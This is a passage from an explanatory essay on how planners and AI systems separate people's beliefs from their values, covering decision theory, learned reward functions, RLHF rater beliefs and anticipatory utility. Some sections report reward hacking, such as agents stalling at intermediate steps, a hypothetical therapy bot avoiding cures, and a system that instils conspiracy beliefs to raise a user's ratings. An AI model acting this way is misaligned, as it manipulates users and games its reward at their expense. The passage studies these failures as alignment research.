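All this evidence can be combined. In the essay "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out everything a person believes and desires from the physical facts about that person. His answer relied partly on charity, which means looking for beliefs and desires that make sense of the person's behaviour and that the person ought to have, given the life they have led.

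We can use charity to judge whether the client by the river is Ana or Bea, which her bets can't show. If she has lived there for thirty years and seen three floods, a flood probability of 0.1 is sensible and 0.5 is hard to explain. If she also has no reason to expect prices to rise ninefold in a flood, she is almost certainly Ana. A newcomer who has read an alarming report about the river and another about shortages after floods could easily be Bea.

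But charity is hard to reconcile with belief substitution, because the planner intervenes when it thinks the person's beliefs are mistaken. Suppose a traveller will pay up to $100 extra to take the train instead of flying, only because she fears a crash, and the chance of dying on the flight is one in ten million. She might think the chance is one in ten thousand and be willing to pay about $1 million to avoid certain death, or she might know the true figure and dread dying in a plane so much that avoiding it is worth $1 billion to her.

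If an interpreter assumes her beliefs are reasonable, the billion-dollar dread is the better explanation of her choice, and the planner should buy her the train ticket. If she has instead misjudged the risk, the train is worth only an extra 10 cents to her once the risk is corrected, and the planner should book the flight. Her other choices could help distinguish these explanations. Someone who takes ordinary risks on the roads probably doesn't value her life at a billion dollars, although she might still feel differently about planes. The more determined an interpreter is to find her beliefs reasonable, the more of her mistakes they will attribute to her utilities, which belief substitution doesn't change.

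A charitable interpreter also has to decide what rule people use to combine probabilities and utilities. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that theorems like Savage's establish a unique probability function only relative to a decision rule. The walker who acts as if rain had a probability of 0.6 might think the probability is 0.8 but treat every chance as closer to even than it is, so that 0.8 counts as 0.6 and 0.2 counts as 0.4. Elliott adds that even the right function would describe only some of her beliefs, because Savage's theory gives no probabilities to a person's own acts.

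All of this assumes that there is a right answer. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines what realists, who think there is one, are committed to. A realist can accept that some differences between representations are only notation. For example, we could replace each of the walker's probabilities with 10 raised to that probability, so that 0.6 becomes 3.98 and 0.4 becomes 2.51, then raise these numbers to the power of the utilities and multiply the results. Each option's new score would be 10 raised to its old score, so taking the umbrella would go from 5 to 100,000 and leaving it from 4 to 10,000. Nothing about the walker has changed, much as a table doesn't change when we measure it in inches.

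Ana and Bea differ by more than a change of notation, because a change of notation would convert each utility into a single new number. A dollar has utility 1 for Ana whether or not there is a flood, but for Bea it has utility 1 in a dry year and 1/9 in a flood. No conversion can turn 1 into both 1 and 1/9. A realist should therefore say that Ana and Bea have different minds, although they make the same bets. This clarifies realism but doesn't prove it to someone who holds the preference-based reading.

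In the discussion below *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, commenters argued about a dog that barks, gets prodded with a hot poker and stops barking. One thought the dog disliked pain as much as ever and had learned that barking leads to it, so only its beliefs had changed. Another thought the prod had probably just weakened the connections in its brain that trigger barking, and that nothing about weaker connections makes them a belief rather than a value. If the dog started barking again as soon as it saw someone throw the poker away, attributing beliefs to it would help predict its behavior. If it stayed quiet for months afterward, there would be less reason to separate its beliefs from its values.

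Wei Dai gave two reasons why human minds might contain a real division between beliefs and values. The first is that a mind that stores probabilities and utilities only has to update the probabilities when it learns something, while one that stored Nesov's two probability functions would have to update both. He also tentatively suggested that evolution favoured shared priors because they make communication easier. A commenter objected that people don't normally separate beliefs from values so precisely, and that nobody consciously does the calculations.

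If Wei Dai is right about shared priors, people who have seen the same evidence should have much the same probabilities, and a planner could attribute most of the remaining differences in their choices to values. But the planner would have to know what the shared prior is, and people's bets are compatible with almost any prior. A human adviser could consult her own expectations, since she would have inherited the same prior. An AI system would have to learn the prior from people, using the kinds of evidence described above.

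## How learned goals absorb a person's mistaken beliefs

AI researchers often have a system learn what people want, because it is hard to write a good goal by hand. The system watches a person act, or shows her pairs of results and asks which she prefers. From this it estimates a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. It then uses its own model of how the world works to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. In doing so, the system carries out belief substitution, using the reward function to represent the person's utilities and replacing her probabilities with its own model.

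Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, in which case the assistant should cook vegetables more often. Or she may dislike vegetables and eat them only because she believes they are healthier, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she likes the taste, it will store her belief about health as a liking for vegetables. It would then have no reason to change the menu even if it learned of an ice cream as healthy as vegetables.

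### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, distinguishes the reward of a situation from its value. The reward is how good the situation is in itself, while the value also counts the rewards that are likely to follow. A chess player who only cares about winning gets no reward from capturing a queen, but the position after the capture has a high value for him because he expects to win.

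Value therefore depends on beliefs. If the player overlooks a checkmate against him, he gives the position too high a value, even though he is right about what he wants. A system that records these values as rewards copies his oversight into its goal.

Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in an example with only three situations. The reward is 0 at the starting point, −1 at the means, and a large number M at the end. The system can stay where it is or try to move on. Trying to move from the starting point succeeds with a small probability ε, while moving from the means always leads to the end. From the end, the system always returns to the starting point. The person wants the highest possible average reward per step.

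Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A system that always tries to move spends about 100 steps at the starting point, one at the means and one at the end, and then begins again. It earns 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.97, which is the best possible result. A system that goes to the means and stays there averages −1, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the means a reward of M/20, or 5:

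| | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always try to move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

The system stays at the means and never goes on to the end, even though the person valued the means only as a way to reach the end. Better beliefs can't help, because the system already has a perfect model of its surroundings, including the fact that the end is one step away.

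A bigger prize doesn't help either. If M doubles, the learned reward of the means doubles too, so staying is still the better choice. The outcome depends on how rarely the system can reach the end. With the means at M/20, staying is better whenever ε is below 1/19, meaning an average wait of more than 19 steps.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment dangerous in this way: high-reward situations that the system can't visit often, and situations that have a high value but a below-average reward and that the system can visit without limit.

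They also prove a more general result about the same three situations. Suppose the learned reward function is a mixture

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

apart from its unit and zero point. However small β is, the system ends up with an average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a mixture with 10% value, their proof shows that an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are sufficient.

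The harm in this theorem comes entirely from confusing value with reward. The values are accurate, so the person doesn't have to be mistaken about anything. If she also wrongly believes the means leads to the end, the system will value a situation that was never any use to her.

### How value gets into the reward function

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues popularised the usual way to learn a reward function from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that she adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to pick the one with the higher total. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends.

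Marklund and colleagues work out what the method learns from someone who looks ahead. They assume that data is unlimited and that each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same situation. The clips in a pair differ only in where they finish, and the person picks the finish with the better prospects. The method must fit her choices using only one number for each situation, so it learns her value function plus a constant.

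In the example above, this gives the starting point a learned reward of 0, the means 97.1 and the end 99.0. The means, a step the person dislikes, now looks almost as good as the goal. With ε at 0.01, the system stays at the means whenever M is greater than about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns some combination of reward and value instead.

The proof that the method learns value holds for any value function, including one based on false beliefs. If the person believes a dead end leads to the goal, the learned reward function will give the dead end a high reward. The system may have an accurate map that shows the dead end, but it will use the map only to find a route there.

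Something like this happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep collecting the learned reward there indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

Rewards that people write by hand can cause similar trouble. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that steered a bicycle and got a reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal without arriving. Researchers reward intermediate steps because this speeds up learning, and in 1999 Ng and colleagues found a way to do so without changing the ranking of policies.

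Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that learned from transcripts might reward the one-minute exercises for their own sake. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the system would get the most reward by repeating the short exercises and never curing anyone. A company would presumably notice this and fix it, but the system might then learn to reward some other intermediate step.

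These cases are suggestive, but the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues don't expect real learned rewards to be exact mixtures of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

### Three models of how people compare clips

One remedy is to give the learning system a better account of how people choose. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three such accounts. A partial trajectory is a record of what a system did and what happened over a limited time, like the clips above.

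The *partial return* is the total reward within the clip, which is what the usual method assumes. The *cumulative advantage* measures how good the moves were. Each move scores zero if it was the best available and less if it wasn't, according to how much expected reward it gave up. The *bootstrapped return* is the total reward within the clip plus the value that the person gives to the situation at the end of it:

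reward at each step + V(final situation).

V is the person's own estimate and may be wrong.

Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid, but a row of five cells can show the idea. The treasure is in cell 5 and is worth 10 points, and each step loses 1 point. The robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it takes one step left to cell 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right to cell 4. A person who knows that the left end is a wall will see B as progress. But if they believe that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, they will think A has brought the robot within one step of the treasure.

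| | Clip A, she believes in the wall | Clip B, she believes in the wall | Clip A, she believes it wraps | Clip B, she believes it wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bootstrapped return | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Partial return favours A whatever she believes, because A is shorter. If she knows about the wall and picks B, a system that assumes partial return can explain her choice only by inferring that cells 3 and 4 are good places to be.

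The other two scores both change with her beliefs, as her choices should, but they lead the system to infer different things from those choices. Suppose she believes that the row wraps around, but it doesn't, and the system's model of the row is correct. With cumulative advantage, the system interprets her choices as if she shared that model. She then seems to think that a robot in cell 1 should move left, into the wall. The system infers that there is a large reward at the left end, and its robot pushes against the wall.

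With bootstrapped return, the system estimates both a reward function and V. It can explain her choice by giving cell 1 a V of 9 while leaving the rewards at 10 for the treasure and −1 for each step. It then discards V, keeps the rewards and plans with its own map, which takes the robot three steps to the right. The person gets her treasure although she was wrong about how to reach it, just as Fred got his diamond.

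A system can tell the two functions apart because V counts only once, at the end of a clip. If two clips end in the same cell, V is the same for both, so any preference between them must come from what happened along the way. A bet on a flood doesn't allow this comparison, because the probability and utility of each outcome always appear multiplied together. With clips, the person sees what happened, and her beliefs about what comes next are added to that.

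### What the theorem and the experiment show

Marklund and Van Roy's main theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that some reward function ranks endless futures, including uncertain ones, as the person does. The second is that she imagines how things will continue after any clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. What she imagines can be false, but in the long run it must not depend on the situation at the end of the clip.

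Given these assumptions, some pair of functions, r for reward and V for value, fits all her comparisons. In any such pair, r ranks endless futures as she does. Her false beliefs can affect r in this construction only by shifting it by a constant, the average reward per step that she expects. This doesn't change the ranking, because it changes every endless future by the same amount per step.

They tested the method on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They simulated two people who both wanted the robot to reach that corner and stay there. One knew about the walls, and the other believed that the grid wrapped around. The second person gave high values to the other corners because each seemed close to the goal.

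The system recovered the same reward function from both. With short clips that never ended in the same place, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when the experimenters multiplied the values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in value outweighed differences in reward. It sped up again when they chose pairs of clips that ended in the same place.

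The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, with some random variation, so the experiment doesn't show that real people choose this way. Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens if a system with unlimited data assumes the wrong model:

| How the person chooses | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | succeeds | can fail | succeeds |
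| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| Bootstrapped return | can fail | can fail | succeeds |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it works whenever either of the other two does. But it can still fail if people judge clips by how good the moves were and are wrong about the environment.

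In the row of cells, cumulative advantage equals bootstrapped return minus the value of the cell where the clip began, as long as the clip shows nothing the person thought impossible. The two models therefore predict the same choices between clips that start in the same cell, and finding out how people really choose would take clips that start in different cells. Suppose someone who knows about the wall sees one robot step back from cell 4 to cell 3 and another step forward from cell 1 to cell 2. If she chooses by bootstrapped return, she prefers the first clip, by 7 to 6, because that robot is still closer to the treasure. If she chooses by cumulative advantage, she prefers the second, by 0 to −2, because that robot made the right move.

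The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on what the person can see in the clip. If part of what happened is hidden from her, a system might learn to make the visible part look good. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their approach with work by Lang and colleagues on this problem.

### What raters believe about the system they are training

People who rate clips also have beliefs about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies these beliefs. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a system learns from people's ratings of its behaviour.

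In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. The car will learn to take that road from the rater's preference, and may go over the edge if it turns out to be a mediocre driver. The rater wanted a quick and safe journey, and was wrong only about how well the car would drive.

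They propose a model in which raters judge each move by how well things would go if the system behaved as they expect after it. The ideal beliefs for raters to hold are the ones that lead to the best system that training on the given clips can produce. Raters with these beliefs don't always expect perfect behaviour, since the system may never be able to behave perfectly.

Dandekar and colleagues then prove a limit on the harm. Suppose the rater misjudges the total future reward of one action in one situation by δ. If each clip shows a single step and the rater makes no random errors, the trained system loses at most

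δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With a δ of 2 and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The mistake only matters if it makes the wrong action look best. In that case the action is worse than the right one by at most δ each time the system takes it, and the discounted number of times can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

For several mistakes, they put the largest δ into the same formula. That is too optimistic when a rater makes two mistakes in the same situation. If she underrates the better action by 0.6 and overrates the worse one by 0.5, she can reverse a true gap of 1, which neither mistake could do alone.

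They also ran a simulation on a grid with cliffs, in which the agent made a random move some of the time. The simulated rater had her own belief about how often this happened. The table compares a rater who was right with one who thought the agent never made random moves:

| How often the agent moves at random | Average return, accurate rater | Average return, rater who assumes no random moves |
|---|---|---|
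| Never | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 3.11 |
| 30% | −3.70 | −4.07 |
| 50% | −7.36 | −8.45 |

The clumsier agents did better when the rater's beliefs were accurate, and otherwise learned to walk too close to the cliffs. At a 30% slip rate, though, the 95% confidence intervals just overlap. At a 10% slip rate, the agent did better with the rater who wrongly assumed that it never slipped.

Finally, they tested whether such beliefs affect real people's ratings. Participants rated 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car, and each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive. Beforehand, some watched an introductory video of the car driving well, some watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and some watched none. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the final comparison used 46 in each group.

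People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about. Still, the groups differed because of what they had watched, and a short video is unlikely to have changed how much they cared about arriving safely. A system that treated their ratings purely as statements of what they want would have learned different goals from the two groups.

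Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the system currently behaves before asking for their ratings. This resembles advice more than belief substitution. It also lets developers steer ratings, so the paper recommends using representative samples of the system's behaviour, including its failures.

### Can a system learn goals from behaviour alone?

The methods above rely on people comparing clips. An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the reward function from what people do. It usually assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, which works badly when someone keeps making the same mistake. Suppose Fred opens box A every morning for ten days, while the diamond is always in box B. If the system assumes that he knows where the diamond is and slips one time in ten, the chance of ten slips in a row is one in ten billion, so it will infer that he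 doesn't want the diamond.

Researchers responded by modelling particular kinds of mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that people act sensibly but misunderstand how their actions affect their surroundings, and proposed an algorithm to estimate that misunderstanding.

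Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any method of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour has to assume something about the person's mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a decision procedure that ignores it and still produces that behaviour.

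Here are four explanations of why the walker takes her umbrella when she expects rain:

- She wants to stay dry and chooses sensibly.
- She wants nothing, and her decision procedure produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to get wet, and always chooses the action that serves this goal worst.

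All four fit everything she does. An observer who assumed that she maximises expected utility could at least learn that she prefers being dry to being wet in the rain, but can't learn even this without that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a system does in this position, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that it can't rule out.

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that scientists' common preference for the simplest theory doesn't rule out the last three explanations, though most people would reject them as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Given a program for the walker's behaviour, a few extra instructions turn it into the second or third explanation. A sensible account of a real person needs a long list of biases and limitations, so they expect it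 to be more complicated than the contrived ones. They present this part of the argument as semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the computer language.

A critic objected that the same argument would count against physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, but it can also be divided in contrived ways, such as with a single "law" that lists every event. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. Also, a sensible account of a person can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce that person's behaviour. If brains contain something like goals, the shortest program for the behaviour might have to include them.

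This is a good reply to the claim that contrived explanations are simpler than the sensible one. It is a weaker reply to the example of the walker who wants to get wet and always does the opposite of what would achieve her goal, because that explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added and so is about as simple. The comparison with physics is also limited, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use any division that gives correct ones, while a system meant to keep a person's goals and replace her beliefs needs the correct division.

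Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or an understandable mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The charity that Lewis asked of interpreters is one example. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it assumes that people prefer the clip whose imagined continuation they prefer. They also note that their method has more information to use, because a clip shows the person an outcome and her choice gives some evidence of how well that outcome meets her goals.

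### Assistants and mistaken users

The same problem can arise with chat assistants, because developers train them on people's ratings of answers. Take Harsanyi's patient Ron, who has pneumonia and wrongly believes that medicine B is the best treatment. Suppose many raters share his belief and prefer answers that recommend B. If a reward function is trained on these ratings and scores only the text of an answer, it will give higher scores to answers that recommend B, even if the assistant can correctly predict that medicine A works better. If the raters could compare what happened to patients who followed each answer, they would prefer the one that recommends A, because they want the patients to recover.

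An assistant might instead try to work out a user's goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for this. In simplified form, the probability of a goal and a belief, given someone's actions, is proportional to

P(goal) × P(belief) × P(actions, given the goal and belief).

Suppose Fred asks for box A. He may want the diamond and think it is in A, or he may want to avoid the diamond and think it is in B. Both explanations predict his request equally well, so their relative probability depends on the observer's priors. If 99% of people want diamonds and Fred is equally likely to think the diamond is in either box, the first explanation is 99 times as probable as the second.

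But suppose box B is made of glass, and there is only a 1% chance that Fred hasn't noticed the diamond in it. The first explanation then has a prior probability of 0.99 × 0.01, and the second has 0.01 × 0.99. They are equally probable, so the observer should ask Fred what he wants.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* avoids this difficulty in its calculation by assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly, so the observer only has to infer the goal and the true situation. This assumption doesn't help an assistant whose users may be mistaken.

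*MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions for AI models, does include people with false beliefs. In one type of question, someone is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object they are looking for, and the model has to say whether they believe the object is inside. In another, someone who still hasn't found what they want has passed a container without checking it and doesn't go back, so they probably don't think the object is in there. Each question requires the model to infer a goal given a belief, or a belief given a goal. An assistant usually has to work out both, which is harder, as the glass box example shows.

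Even a correct inference can go out of date. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's evaluations depend on a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie approves of and then trains on that fixed standard. If Charlie initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

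Updating the standard as Charlie changes creates a different problem. In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first rates this at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates seeing more of them at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because his new ratings soon make up for the initial loss. The system has then given him a false belief, and this raises the total because his ratings depend on what he believes.

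A system can also learn from a person's choices without separating their beliefs from their goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has a system learn a single score for each act, without assuming that the score splits into probabilities and utilities. Such a system can't mistake a belief for a goal, because it doesn't try to identify either, but it also can't replace the person's beliefs. For the walker, it might learn a score of 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. When the forecast improves, it can't work out from these scores how much of her preference came from expecting rain, so it needs to see what she chooses once she has heard the new forecast.

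## When hope and dread are part of what a person values

Someone waiting for an operation may spend the weeks beforehand in hope or in dread, and those feelings make the weeks better or worse for her however the operation goes. Economists call the value of such feelings anticipatory utility. It depends on what a person expects, whether or not she is right to expect it.

### Beliefs inside the outcome

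In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to cover feelings such as hope and dread. Their "psychological expected utility" theory adds a person's beliefs to the description of what she gets. Caplin gives a simple version in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), for cases with two possible results, one good and one bad. A prize is a pair (p, x), where x is the result and p is the probability the person gave to the good result while she waited. Utility is U(p, x) instead of U(x), and people still maximise its expected value.

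A planner with its own probabilities Q would give act A the score

Σ Q(s) × U(p_A, A(s)),

where p_A is the probability that the person will give to the good result if the planner chooses A. The planner's Q measures how likely each result is, while p_A is part of what the person gets. Belief substitution should therefore replace her probabilities as weights but leave p_A alone.

Suppose recovery is worth 10 to a patient. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of recovering, but the true chance is 0.3. While she waits, each unit of expected value adds 0.5 to her utility, so U(p, recovery) = 10 + 5p and U(p, no recovery) = 5p. Plan A leaves her treatment and her belief as they are. Plan B raises the true chance to 0.4, but she can't have the new treatment without learning that figure. Here are the scores from three planners:

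| What the planner counts | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 3 | 4 |
| Outcomes, plus the hope she would feel if she knew the true chance | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Outcomes, plus the hope she will actually feel | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The first planner picks B because it ignores her feelings. The second counts them but replaces her probability everywhere, so it treats her as worried when she is cheerful. Only the third uses the formula correctly, and it picks A.

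The answer depends on how much hope matters. If each unit of value the patient expects adds w to a plan's score, Plan A scores 3 + 8w and Plan B scores 4 + 4w, so A is better only when w exceeds 0.25. The example also leaves out disappointment. Under Plan A the patient expects 5 units more than she will get on average. If each of those units later lowered Plan A's score by 0.2, the two plans in the example would tie.

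### Can the planner find out how much hope matters?

Expected utility theory can account for these feelings if the outcomes are described more fully, as with the bathing suit. "No recovery after a hopeful month" is then a different outcome from "no recovery after a month of dread", and U(p, x) captures this difference. But the planner has to know that the feelings belong in the outcome and how much they count.

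The planner can't learn w, the value the patient places on each unit of hope, from her choices between treatments. If she believes that a treatment gives her a chance p of recovery, she expects 10p from the result and 10wp from the wait, for a total of 10p × (1 + w). She therefore ranks the treatment with the highest p first whatever w is. Kőszegi's *Emotional Agency* (2006), an economic model of advisers who care about people's feelings, makes the same point about feelings that rise in proportion to expected results. Two patients could therefore rank every treatment the same way even if w is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. The third planner would choose B for the first patient and A for the second. This resembles the problem with Ana and Bea, except that here the planner may know exactly what both patients believe.

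Asking the patient to choose between the two plans doesn't help either. To compare them she has to know the true chances, and Plan A is then worth only 4.5 to her, compared with 6 for Plan B. Caplin describes combinations like Plan A, in which the belief differs from the true chance, as "not personally feasible". The patient can't give herself a hope that she knows to be false, though someone else may be able to give it to her or let her keep it. She can rank such combinations only in imagination, which Caplin compares to the thought experiments that Savage's theory requires.

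Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, conclude that choices in the usual sense can't provide a utility function that settles how much an expert should tell people. In his lecture, Caplin lists other evidence that might help, including people's reports of their moods, physiological measurements and records of how they spend their time. He calls using such data challenging, since one has to decide which states of mind matter and how to measure them.

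### Choosing not to know

People do make choices about information, and these reveal something about their feelings. In one of Caplin's examples, a person may have an incurable disease that will begin in ten years. Let p be her probability of being free of it. Her utility is αp + (1 − α) if she is free of it and βp if she isn't, so α and β say how much hope matters in each case. Her expected utility at belief p is

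K(p) = p × [αp + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) × βp = Δp² + (1 − Δ)p, where Δ = α − β.

Suppose p is one half and a perfect test is available. The test would move p to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so taking it is worth the average of K(1) and K(0), which is 0.5. Without the test, she has K(0.5) = 0.5 − Δ/4. She should refuse the test if Δ is negative, which means that hope matters more to her if she has the disease. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, for example, not knowing is worth 0.55, compared with 0.5 for taking the test.

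Caplin also offers a more natural interpretation, in which K curves because feelings aren't proportional to beliefs. Many people can tolerate middling odds but can't bear to learn that the truth is bad, so they lose more from bad news than they gain from good news.

The patient in the earlier example has no such curve. She expects good and bad news to balance, leaving her probability at 0.8 on average, so she has no reason to avoid news. The planner keeps quiet because it expects the truth to lower her probability to 0.3. It has this reason only because she is mistaken, and she couldn't have the same reason without correcting her mistake.

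*New Developments in Physician Agency* (Barigozzi and Levaggi, 2005), a survey of economic models of doctors and patients, notes, citing behavioural medicine, that anxious patients may avoid seeing a doctor or learning easily available facts about their health. Other patients want to know even if the news is bad. The survey also describes Kőszegi's (2003) result that a sufficiently anxious patient may do best to stay ignorant, even though this leads to worse treatment. Partial information can be a compromise. Barigozzi and Levaggi suggest that this is why some anxious people search the Internet, which tells them less than a doctor or a test would.

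*Information Greenhouse* (2024) notes that researchers commonly understand avoidance as a way to manage hope, anxiety and suspense. But missed appointments are weak evidence for this, because people also stay away when they are busy, distrust the doctor or doubt that treatment would help. A better test would offer people a free result that they couldn't act on, and vary only how frightening it might be.

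Fear can also discourage people from protecting themselves. In Caplin's model, which draws on Kim Witte's work on frightening health messages, fear is proportional to the danger multiplied by the attention a person gives it. Suppose a precaution cuts someone's risk from 0.3 to 0.2 but makes her think about the disease 60% more. Her fear rises from 0.3 to 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. A more intense warning multiplies both numbers, so the precaution adds even more fear and she is less inclined to take it. If the precaution cut the risk to 0.1 instead, her fear would fall to 0.16, and a stronger warning would make her more inclined to take it. A planner that assumed she responded only to risk would expect the warning to do no harm in either case.

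### A doctor who decides what to tell

In Caplin and Leahy's model, a patient is waiting for an operation and thinks it equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which it is and can prove it. As Barigozzi and Levaggi set out the model, a patient who prefers to remain uncertain has anticipatory utility

a × p − b × (p − ½)²,

where p is her probability that the operation is low-risk. The first term is the pleasure of expecting good news. The second is the discomfort of moving away from uncertainty, and for patients who prefer to know, its sign is positive.

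The doctor wants only what is good for the patient. Like the third planner, the doctor uses the patient's own belief to evaluate her feelings and the true probability to evaluate the operation's expected result. Nothing the doctor says changes the operation, so the decision about what to tell her depends only on her feelings.

Let a and b both be 1. If the patient hears nothing and still gives each kind of operation a probability of one half, her anticipatory utility is 0.5. It is 0.75 if she learns the operation is low-risk and −0.25 if she learns it is high-risk. Always telling her gives an average of 0.25, so she is better off not being told.

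But a kind doctor can't keep silent consistently. When the operation is low-risk, telling her raises her utility from 0.5 to 0.75, so the doctor tells her. She knows this, and infers from silence that the operation is high-risk, which leaves her at −0.25 anyway. The doctor ends up telling every patient everything, including those who would rather not know. (With this formula, the argument requires b to be less than 2a. Otherwise even good news would be unwelcome to such a patient.)

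Plan A has the same weakness. Its 4 units of hope depend on the patient not asking why the planner has said nothing. If she knows that the planner keeps quiet about bad odds, she can infer from its silence that the odds are bad.

Kőszegi adds a choice of treatment, and first considers a doctor who can recommend a treatment but can't prove the diagnosis. Aggressive treatment suits patients with a reasonable hope of survival, and palliative care, which relieves symptoms, suits those who are dying. Being recommended aggressive treatment is therefore good news, so a doctor who wants to cheer patients up recommends it too often.

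To put numbers on this, suppose that the best health patients can attain is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that aggressive treatment is right for those above 0.5. The wrong treatment costs a patient four times her distance from 0.5. Feelings make up three quarters of her utility and health one quarter. In Kőszegi's model, the doctor then recommends aggressive treatment to everyone above 0.25. The table shows the average health that each group can expect:

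| | Honest recommendations | Kind recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients told to have palliative care | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Patients told to have aggressive treatment | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The patients understand what the doctor is doing, so these figures also measure their hope. Both groups are less hopeful than they would be with an honest doctor. A recommendation of aggressive treatment is weaker evidence of good prospects than an honest doctor's would be, and some patients who receive it are getting the wrong treatment. Kőszegi proves that as feelings matter more, the doctor's temptation grows and average health and hope both fall.

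The results change if the doctor can prove a diagnosis but can't prove that they don't have one yet. Silence is then ambiguous, so the doctor can reveal good news and hide bad news. If the patient also has to choose a treatment, the doctor may reveal very bad news as well, to prevent a serious mistake, and keep quiet only about mediocre news.

Kőszegi suggests that advisers can do better by publicly committing to a rule. Governments face the same temptation when they warn the public. He argues that without some commitment, the American government would have issued too few reliable warnings of terrorism after September 11th, for fear of alarming people. In his account, the Department of Homeland Security kept its threat level high even when it had little information, because it couldn't sustain a truly informative system.

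Most of these results assume that patients aren't fooled by the doctor. Kőszegi leaves open what happens when patients are naive, as the patient in Plan A is. A planner might well fool a patient with Plan A once, but that is harder to do when people know it is the policy.

### Optimal expectations

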